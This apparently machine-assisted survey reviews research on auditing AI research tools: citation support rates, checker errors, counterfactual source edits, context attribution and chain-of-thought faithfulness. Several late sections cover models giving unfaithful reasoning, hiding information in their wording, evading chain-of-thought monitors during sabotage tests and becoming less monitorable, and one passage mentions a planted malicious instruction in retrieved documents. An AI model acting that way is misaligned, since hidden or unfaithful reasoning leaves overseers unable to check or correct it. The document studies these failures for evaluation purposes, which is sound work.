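Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial legal research tools in spring 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Two of the tools hallucinated in around 17% of their answers, and the third, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, in 33%. Two labelers, working separately, agreed on 85% of a sample (kappa 0.77). The figures are now mainly of historical interest. LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool before the revised paper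 appeared.

Magesh and colleagues observed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the tool added citations after writing the text and suppressed any case with a warning flag. If so, the claims most likely to be wrong were the ones without a citation. This is still worth testing for with citation recall, which would catch uncited claims that citation precision would miss completely.

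### Audits of research tools

Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models inside the same research agent and applied three checks to each citation: whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. A language model did the second and third checks. These are six of the 14:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
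| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. But for every model, the cited sources supported the claims much less often. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. Three open-source models often failed to produce a report with citations.

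The gap between relevance and support is so large that some of it is probably real, even if the judge makes mistakes. The exact figures are less reliable. The paper describes 130 research questions, but each model's success rate is a multiple of 1/30, and several of these rates are impossible with 130 questions. The main results therefore probably come from 30 questions per model. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's support decisions by hand to calibrate it, but does not report how often the reviewers agreed with it.

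One experiment varied how many tool calls (searches or page visits) the agent could make. With a limit of two, the judge found that 79% of GPT-5.4's citations and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's supported the claims they were attached to. With a limit of 150, the figures were 17% and 58%, an average fall of 42 percentage points, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, because a model with more pages to keep apart may credit facts to the wrong ones. That is plausible, but the average combines very different declines for the two models, of 62 and 22 points. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between two and ten calls, when there wasn't yet much to overload it. From ten to 100 calls, its score fell only from 46% to 37%. Another possible explanation is that an agent with two calls writes a shorter, simpler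 report with fewer claims that could be wrong. The tables omit confidence intervals and the number of citations at each setting, so it's hard to know how much of the pattern is noise. The experiment also isn't a good reason to limit a tool to two searches, because the score doesn't account for what the report missed.

DeepTRACE used 303 questions to test finished products instead of bare models, with results as of August 2025. It measured "citation accuracy", the share of citations that support their statement. This is citation precision with each citation tested separately. GPT-5 deep research scored 79%, You.com's equivalent 72%, Copilot's Think Deeper mode 62% and Perplexity's deep research mode 58%. Gemini Deep Research's score is 50% in the paper's table but 40% in its text.

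DeepTRACE's results table has other oddities. Three measures for GPT-5 deep research have the same value, 87.5%, and a fourth is 12.5%. The table also lists 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements as unsupported by any of its sources. That is hard to reconcile with a citation accuracy of 58%, unless nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the filter had excluded as irrelevant. Given these problems, DeepTRACE is more useful for its method than for its ranking.

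Other audits could copy the method's practice of comparing every statement with every source the tool listed, not only with those cited for it. If the cited source doesn't support a claim but another listed source does, the citation needs correcting. If no listed source supports the claim, it may need deleting.

The SourceCheckup study also examined this gap, testing whether the sources that language models cite support the medical statements in their answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even when the model retrieved documents.

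"Fully supported" is a demanding standard for a whole answer. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, and the claims are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 60% chance of being fully supported, and one with 50 claims has about an 8% chance. Magesh and colleagues note that Westlaw's tool, which had the most hallucinated answers, also wrote the longest answers. Rates per answer therefore shouldn't be ranked together with rates per claim.

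The broadcasters' audit also counted answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The 31% mixes failures of recall with failures of precision, because the audit counted both missing sources and sources that didn't support the claim. Of Gemini's answers, 42% had no link to any specific page.

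The prompts may have made the results worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other outlets or to nothing. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that the request may have caused this. The test is fair because people ask for particular sources, but the rate of such errors could be lower for questions without such a request.

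The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of the BBC's own answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The share with sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for three of the assistants and stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), from July, still gives the 2025 figures, so no later international round seems to have appeared. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish research organisation presented a replication in January 2026 and found similar results.

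These audits show that in 2025 and early 2026, a working link to a relevant page was weak evidence that the page supported the claim. None of them covers the models on sale at the end of 2026, so anyone who wants to know how often a current tool's sources support its claims will have to measure it.

### How the checker changes the score

In the invented report, the claim that one patient in 20 stopped taking the drug has no citation, but the next claim cites the national guideline. Onweller and colleagues' matching rule treats the guideline as the source for both claims if they are in the same passage. Their method also judges each citation separately, so the two price lists fail. The software would find seven claim–citation pairs, two of which pass. The score is 0.29, compared with a precision of 0.67 under Gao and colleagues' rule.

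The checker also needs to read enough of the page. In Onweller and colleagues' relevance check, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. This is usually enough to identify the topic but would be far too little to check support, because the results of a scientific paper come much later. It is unclear whether the support check had the same limit. The paper mentions the limit only for relevance and describes the support check as using the retrieved source, but its pseudocode passes the same page content to both checks. If the limit did apply to both, the support for many of the "unsupported" claims may have been in the part that the judge never saw. The limit could also explain some of the decline with more searching, if agents that search longer cite details from deeper in long documents. Anyone who reuses the method should first check the code for this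 limit.

A checker may also be unable to open a page that a person could read. Reddit, for example, blocks many automated requests, and 18% of GPT-5.1's links in one test went to Reddit. Rao and colleagues, who ran the test, opened some of these links by hand, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as working. GPT-5.1's dead-link rate was therefore 8.5%, but it would have been 26.7% if they had counted all the Reddit links as dead.

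The Wayback Machine also has gaps, so a dead link to a real page that it never archived looks invented. Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative, mainly because they excluded links that returned a "forbidden" error, but mistaking unarchived pages for invented ones pushes the rates up.

A measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on the database used to check citations. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked every statute article they cited against a database of articles cited by Ukrainian courts. Any article missing from the database counted as hallucinated. The first version of the database held about 467,000 citation records, and the models' hallucination rates were 15% to 21%. Ten weeks later, the database had grown to 331 million records. Ovcharov rescored the same answers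 and found rates between 0.1% and 1.1%.

He used a separate register of legislation to find out which version was right. The small database had flagged 54 different citations from a fifth system, which he left out of the main comparison because it retrieved documents from the same court records. All 54 were real articles, including six consecutive articles of the Customs Code that form the chapter on customs offences, exactly what the question asked about. The large database flagged only four. Two had article numbers beyond the end of their codes and were certainly invented. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited. The last may have been a repealed article, but he couldn't confirm this.

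With the larger database, nearly every citation passed, so the test couldn't distinguish between the four models. Results from the small database had appeared to rank the models, but those differences were also within the range of chance. Ovcharov concludes that checking whether articles exist can catch invented ones if the database is nearly complete, but can't rank models at the sample sizes people normally use.

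His test also doesn't measure whether the cited sources support the claims, since a model can cite a real article that has no bearing on the question. The original 15% to 21% and the 17% to 33% from Magesh and colleagues measure different things, although he notes that the first looked like confirmation of the second. He describes the 17% to 33% as rates of fabricated citations, but they were rates of answers that were either incorrect or misgrounded.

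All these checkers tend to record "couldn't find it" as "isn't there". Auditors can avoid this by reporting the number of unreadable and unresolved sources separately. They can also have a person open a sample of the failures. When Rao and colleagues did something similar, using a real browser to check 600 links their program couldn't classify, 89% turned out to be live or merely blocked.

### What a perfect score leaves open

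Even if every claim in a report has a citation and every cited page states the claim, the tool may have written the claims from memory and found the pages afterwards, and the pages may be poor sources. In the broadcasters' study, Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. If the article did report such a trial, the citation would pass a support check, because the only problem is that the article is out of date.

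Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla's unpopularity on a satirical newspaper column, and an audit of support would not flag this either. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether a source is adequate as a separate question from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. For health claims, it suggests checking the study's design, how current it is, which population it covers and which institution is behind it.

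Checking citations also misses omissions. When asked how long Vladimir Putin has been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The journalist who reviewed the answer objected that these sites don't mention the constitutional changes that let him stay in office. Yet every date in such an answer could be correct and properly cited. A tool can even raise both its recall and its precision by deleting claims it can't support, including a warning that the evidence is mixed.

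A citation audit often doesn't test the tool's conclusion. A sentence such as "overall, the benefits outweigh the risks" is usually the tool's own inference from several sources, so no single page states it. Some auditors will exclude it as not needing a citation, and others will mark it as unsupported even if it follows from the evidence. Either way, users don't learn whether the inference is sound, and many of them will act only on that sentence.

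## Did the answer come from the sources and reasons the tool gives?

A claim can pass a citation audit even if the model produced it from memory and added a supporting citation afterwards. The cited page does support the claim, but the tool may have ignored documents that contradict it.

### Citations that follow the words

Wallat and colleagues, who named this behaviour post-rationalization, tested for it in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it onto a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. The pasted phrase had no context and gave no new reason to believe the claim. If the citation moved to the altered passage, the model was probably matching words rather than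 recording where it had found the answer.

In reruns where the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57% when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that recorded what the model cited when nothing was planted. The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited these passages in 79% to 90% of planted runs. It cited them in 100% of runs without planting, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected them for being cited, so the high rate in planted runs doesn't show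 that planting caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% may be too high, depending on how strictly they matched citations to claims.

For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero, and planting moved 9% to 15% of the citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages. On a fourth set, about other web pages, it moved 3%. Both studies found the effect, but its size depends on the set-up. They used different models, phrases and scoring rules, so it's hard to say why one found 57% and the other roughly 14%.

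In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

This shows that the citation was unreliable, but not that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read the passage about Ledger, answered from it and then attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that a model citing the cartoon passage could simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, because that passage contains the words of the answer after the planting.

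They ran the same test on three search agents that other developers had built from this model by rewarding correct final answers. None of the agents cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

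### Changing what the sources say

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes to match. The tester needs to control which documents the tool can read, because a tool with web access may find an unaltered copy. The table lists six changes.

| Change | What an expert would do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the only document that supports a claim | Drop the claim, or present it as background knowledge | The claim remains, with a citation to a document that doesn't support it |
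| Reverse a trial's finding | Revise the conclusion, or explain why the trial is hard to believe | The answer cites the trial for its original finding |
| Change a number | Report the new number, and query it if it looks wrong | The old number appears with a citation to the altered document |
| Add an irrelevant paper | Ignore it | The paper changes the conclusion, or the answer cites it as support |
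| Add a retracted paper, with its retraction notice | Exclude it, or mention the retraction | The answer treats it as ordinary evidence |
| Ask something the documents can't answer | Say that they don't answer it | The tool gives a confident answer and cites them |

Numbers make the cleanest test because software can score the result. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked six small open models the same question again. A model that gave the new number had used the passages, while one that gave the old number had answered from memory. Among answers that fit either case, the share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, even though the old number no longer appeared in any passage.

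The rate depended on the size of the change to the date. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. An expert who read that a modern film came out in 1850 would also trust their memory, so some of these answers are reasonable except for the citation. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, did better in about a quarter of all cases. It gave both the number in the passage and the number from its memory, and flagged that the source looked wrong. The other five models almost never did this.

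Abbas and colleagues also conclude that checking whether a cited passage supports an answer can't reveal whether the answer came from memory. That is true almost by definition in ordinary use, but their experiment is weaker evidence for it than they suggest. After the edit, the cited passages no longer contained the remembered number, so a competent checker should have rejected those citations. Their checker, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another, did no better than chance, which mostly shows that the checker was poor.

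The crudest way to test whether a model can answer from memory is to remove every document. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that, with no documents, a DeepSeek model answered 37% of 3,869 benchmark questions exactly right and Qwen3-32B answered 19%. But a model that can answer from memory doesn't necessarily do so when it has documents. One of the models Abbas and colleagues tested could give the right number from memory for 220 claims, but it still followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

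Replacing the documents with irrelevant text can show that two equally accurate tools differ in how much they rely on their sources. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes two versions of a medical agent with almost the same accuracy, 75.1% and 74.6%. When irrelevant text replaced the evidence, the first version lost 16.6 points. The second, whose training had rewarded only correct answers, lost 5.2 points, so it relied much less on the evidence.

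Research agents can also give too much weight to whatever they see first. *DeepRewind* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by giving it supportive, contradictory or distracting material at the start of its research. All three made the agent less reliable, contradictory material most of all.

There is less evidence on how tools handle questions their sources can't answer. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to reply "I don't know" if the five passages didn't contain enough information, and the models did so for 15% to 52% of questions, depending on the model and the dataset. Nobody had established which questions the passages could answer, so a high rate might reflect caution or poor reading. A proper test would mix answerable and unanswerable questions and count both invented answers and needless refusals.

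### When a tool should doubt its sources

An answer shouldn't always follow an altered source. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave seven models the abstracts of the studies behind 81 published meta-analyses and asked for a conclusion. AI judges compared the answers with the published conclusions and scored them from 0 to 5. With the real abstracts, the models averaged between 2.5 and 3.2. When Ha and colleagues reversed the claims in every abstract, the averages fell to about 1, lower than the models had scored with no abstracts.

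Ha and colleagues call this a universal vulnerability, because the models accepted false evidence. In a test of source dependence, the same result is good, because the models' conclusions matched the documents. All the abstracts were reversed together, so they didn't contradict one another, and a careful reader new to the topic would probably have made the same mistake. The tester has to decide in advance whether the test should reward following the documents or rejecting false evidence.

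The case for doubt is stronger when the evidence is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions and the trials that answered them, and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a SIM card, or a poison such as mustard gas. An expert could reasonably accept an unfamiliar drug name, but not a SIM card. The nine models they tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded to all four kinds of substitution in much the same way. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by more than 13 percentage points on average. In its reasoning, one model reinterpreted the SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material.

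The questions began with phrases such as "Given these studies", so a literal answer wasn't wrong, though a useful answer would have included a warning.

So memory can rightly overrule a source, provided that the answer mentions the conflict.

An incomplete alteration can also spoil the test. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the text of the passages but not in their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title. Correcting this cut the measured rates roughly in half. An altered trial report has more places where the original finding could remain, including the abstract, tables and discussion.

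People can check the alterations before the test. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a model edited papers to damage their research logic, and annotators judged 91% of the edits plausible. The study also included edits that shouldn't affect a verdict on the science, such as changing American spelling to British.

Harmless edits and repeat runs with no edits are good controls for research tools too. In the study by Lagisz and colleagues, about 11% of Elicit's answers differed between identical runs, so an edit that changed 15% of them would have shown very little.

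### Measuring influence by removing text

Ablation means removing part of the input and measuring the effect. The simplest version removes one document at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the calculation. The score of document *i* is:

score(i) = log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all documents except i)

P is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. A high score means the answer becomes much less likely without the document.

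The method can underrate sources that give the same information. If a trial report and a review give the same figure, removing either one might lower the probability of the answer only from 95% to 94%. Each would then score just 0.01, even if removing both would lower the probability to 5%. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines this problem in long documents that repeat the same fact.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations instead. Their method splits the documents into small sources, usually sentences, and keeps or drops each one at random. It then calculates the probability *p* of the original answer and converts it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better. After repeating this, perhaps 32 times, it fits the formula:

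log odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here *v* is 1 if a source was present and 0 if it was absent. Each weight *w* is the influence of one source. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

Here is an invented example with two sources:

| Sources present | Probability of the answer | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Trial report and review | 0.95 | 2.94 |
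| Trial report only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Review only | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.30 | −0.85 |

Adding the trial report raises the log odds of this answer by 2.94 if the review is present and by 3.05 if it isn't, so its weight is about 3.0. The review's weight is about 0.8. (This leaves out the LASSO adjustment.) The constant *b* is about −0.8, which corresponds to a 31% chance of giving this answer with no sources at all. The model was therefore already somewhat likely to give this answer, but the trial report accounts for most of the increase in the log odds when both sources are added.

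Random combinations work better when facts are repeated, because a quarter of them will drop both copies of a fact that appears twice. If the fact appears ten times, only one combination in 1,024 drops every copy, and a few dozen runs probably won't include that combination.

In tests on two small models, ContextCite identified influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives, even with only 32 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid a malicious instruction in the documents. When the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

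It is much worse at detecting answers from memory. When Abbas and colleagues used it to rank claims by how likely they were to have come from the model's memory, the ranking was no better than chance. Their explanation is that removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer, whereas changing a number in it forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory. The best method they tried compared the model's probabilities with and without the documents, at the exact word in dispute. Given one claim from memory and one from the documents, it ranked them correctly about 79% of the time. But it mostly detected whether a claim was already in the model's memory, not whether the model had used that memory to answer.

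All these calculations need the model's probabilities, which companies often don't release. Someone testing a commercial tool will usually have to alter the documents and compare the answers instead.

### Changing the reasoning

Many models write step-by-step text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A research tool may show users this text, or a summary of it, as an account of how it reached its conclusion. Researchers test this stated reasoning much as they test citations.

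In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts, such as a set of worked examples in which the right option is always (A). According to the summary in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), the models wrote reasoning that justified answers they had taken from such cues.

Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut short the written reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The models could still reach the correct answer despite the cuts and mistakes. How much they relied on the written reasoning varied by task, from heavily to seemingly not at all.

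If a model gives the same answer after reading only half its reasoning, it didn't need the other half. The result is harder to interpret when the tester inserts an error. If the tester changes "412 adults" to "214 adults" in the model's notes and the final answer stays the same, the model may not have used the notes, or it may have corrected the number by rereading the trial report, as an expert would. To find out which happened, the tester has to read what the model wrote after the altered note.

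To test whether the reasoning leaves something out, the tester asks a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has omitted something that made a difference. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on models trained to reason at length. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that these models disclosed the hints 1% to 20% of the time, which is better read as a typical range than as a ceiling. It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 open models, whose faithfulness scores ranged from 40% to 90%.

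Planted hints are artificial, but models can give misleading reasons without them. For example, a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A, and justify each answer differently. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies on ordinary benchmarks. Models that think at length gave misleading reasons less often than others, but still gave some.

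### Does stated reasoning tell you anything?

Sceptics conclude from these experiments that stated reasoning is poor evidence of how an answer arose. A model can settle on an answer and write a justification afterwards. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two further possibilities. A model may need to produce the reasoning text to calculate its answer, even though the words don't describe the calculation, or it may hide information in its choice of words. No single test catches all three. Giving the model hints reveals after-the-fact justification, altering or cutting the text shows whether the model needs it, and paraphrasing the text can expose hidden information.

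The more hopeful view is that tests on easy questions show too little, because models have little need to write down easy reasoning. If a task is too hard to do without written steps, the steps have to contain information that the model needs. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Emmons and colleagues, makes this argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar one in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*.

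There is also evidence that explanations are useful on fairly simple tasks. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each one would answer about a slightly different patient. The measure is:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

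If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.25, because it removes a quarter of the errors. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, so they contained some information about the model that wrote them. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it did swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes.

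The hopeful view depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down, and that amount is growing. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested models on more than 30,000 questions without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on problems that take a person a little over three minutes, and this limit had been doubling roughly every year. The median forecast was that it could pass seven minutes by 2028. That forecast may already be too low, since Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as saying that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning is "greatly expanded".

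OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in the wording, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, a passage of the card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* describes the decline in monitorability as significant across most output lengths.

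Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. In Anthropic's internal tests, by contrast, unfaithful reasoning was becoming less common in more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. The OpenAI findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, for example while sabotaging a task, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model will describe its reading of a clinical trial.

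If the sceptics are right, altering the tool's notes halfway through a long research task will often leave its conclusion unchanged. A user's remark that they hope the drug works may also shift the conclusion without appearing anywhere in the tool's written reasoning. If the hopeful view is right, reviewing 40 papers takes far more than the three minutes' worth of thinking the tool can do without writing it down. It will have to rely on its notes, so the notes should show where its figures came from, and changing them should change the report.

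Each view may be right about a different part of the work, because a long task contains many short decisions. A tool probably can't combine results from 40 papers without writing some of them down. But an expert might need only a minute or two to decide which of two conflicting trials to believe, and a model could make that decision without writing down its real reason. If so, the notes are a better guide to where a number came from than to why the tool preferred one trial. They may not reliably show even where a number came from, because agents sometimes ignore results they have recorded, as Ríos-García and colleagues found. A tester can check for both problems on the same task by changing one figure in the notes in one run and stating in the prompt which result the user hopes for in another.

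## At which step did an error enter?

An audit of the final report can show a developer that a claim lacks support, but not which part of the tool to repair. Hirsch and colleagues traced one such claim through AI-Q, an open-source research tool from Nvidia. The report stated that the US Space Force planned to add tracking data on objects near the Moon to shared databases, and it cited real articles that don't mention this. The search service had invented the plan when it summarised the pages it found. A researcher agent copied the plan into its notes, along with the web addresses, and the agent that assembled the report (the orchestrator) repeated the notes accurately. A developer who saw only the report might well rewrite the orchestrator's instructions, which wouldn't fix the error.

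Some faults don't change the final answer. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. An AI judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs.

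### How losses compound

Suppose claims pass through five hand-offs between agents, and each hand-off leaves 95% of them intact. About 77% (0.95⁵) survive all five. For 95% to survive, each hand-off would have to leave about 99% intact.

This calculation assumes that losses are independent and that no later step repairs them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of models' reasoning, finds that models often correct their own wrong steps before they reach an answer. A separate agent may not be able to correct an earlier agent's mistake, because it may receive only a note and not the material behind it. In an example from *MiroFlow* (2026), one agent misread a low-resolution image and the next, which lacked the details, accepted the result.

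Measured losses accumulate, though not always at a constant rate. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked models to edit a document and then undo the edit in a separate session, which should restore the original. One task was to split a set of accounts into files by category and merge them again. Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 96.8% for similarity to the original after one round trip and 80.9% after ten. If every round trip had lost the same proportion as the first, the final score would have been 72%. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell from 94.2% to 73.1%, compared with 55% at a constant rate of loss. The losses may have slowed because the most fragile content went first, or because the test repeated the same few edits.

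A short test is still a poor predictor of accuracy over a long run. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip (91.5% and 91.1%), but after ten they scored 48.3% and 64.1%. These tasks involve reworking whole documents, so the rates may not apply to research tools.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues' method takes one sentence from an agent's output, together with everything the agent received, and assumes that what it received was correct. GPT-5 mini then makes the judgements:

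1. It copies out, word for word, the passages in the input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
2. It finds out which of these passages have citations and discards the rest. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the error is *reliance on uncited input*.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
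4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support the sentence, it has *insufficient citations*.

A sentence that passes every step counts as correct. In one case of uncited output, AI-Q's orchestrator paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation. In a case of insufficient citations, the researcher reported that PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release includes the $1 billion figure, but the percentage came from documents the researcher didn't cite.

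"Hallucination" here means only that the agent's input doesn't support the sentence. One sentence with this label made points that are on the cited page but weren't in the notes given to the orchestrator. The model may have known the page from its training.

Hirsch and colleagues used the method to measure how often each agent makes mistakes, sampling up to ten sentences per agent on each of 20 research questions. They also used it to find where the final report's errors began. For each sentence that its citations didn't support, they tested the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator had made no mistake, they moved back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and continued until they found a fault or reached an original document.

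They tested the three highest-ranked open-source tools on a public leaderboard:

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes by each agent** | | | |
| Extracting snippets from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising the results of one search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting the report | – | 61.6% | – |
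| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| **Final errors that began with the orchestrator** | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Agents that condense a single document make few mistakes, while most of those that combine material make many. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a snippet inherits its citation from its page and so can't fail the citation tests. But 79% of the mistakes in AI-Q's research notes were hallucinations, and more than half of the sampled sentences in those notes contained something the input didn't support.

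The choice of model matters too. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and a much smaller model as its researcher, which may explain why the researcher does worse. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, but its mistake rate still rises from 14.9% for single pages to 92.5% for the final report, which suggests that combining material is itself harder than working from a single page.

AI-Q's orchestrator accounts for 84.7% of the final errors even though the researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The tracing rule also stops at the first fault it finds when working backward from an error, so if the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. Fixing every fault in the orchestrator would therefore remove fewer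 than 84.7% of the errors.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter definition: the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Testing this directly requires correcting the step and rerunning everything after it, which quickly adds up to a lot of computation.

### How far to trust the trace

To check the method, annotators labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports. Their agreed labels matched the method's verdicts 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The kappa between the human annotators was 0.71 before a third person settled disagreements, so the method did only somewhat worse than a second person would have. With only 50 sentences, though, the true match rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 86%. A trace through several agents also needs several correct verdicts in a row, so the method's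 errors can compound.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two repairs to AI-Q separately, each on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
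| With original snippets | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the standard errors of 3 to 4 points. The added instruction may also have replaced some errors with others. Uncited output by the orchestrator fell from 48% to 13% of errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's errors. The orchestrator probably began to attach citations that didn't fully support its sentences.

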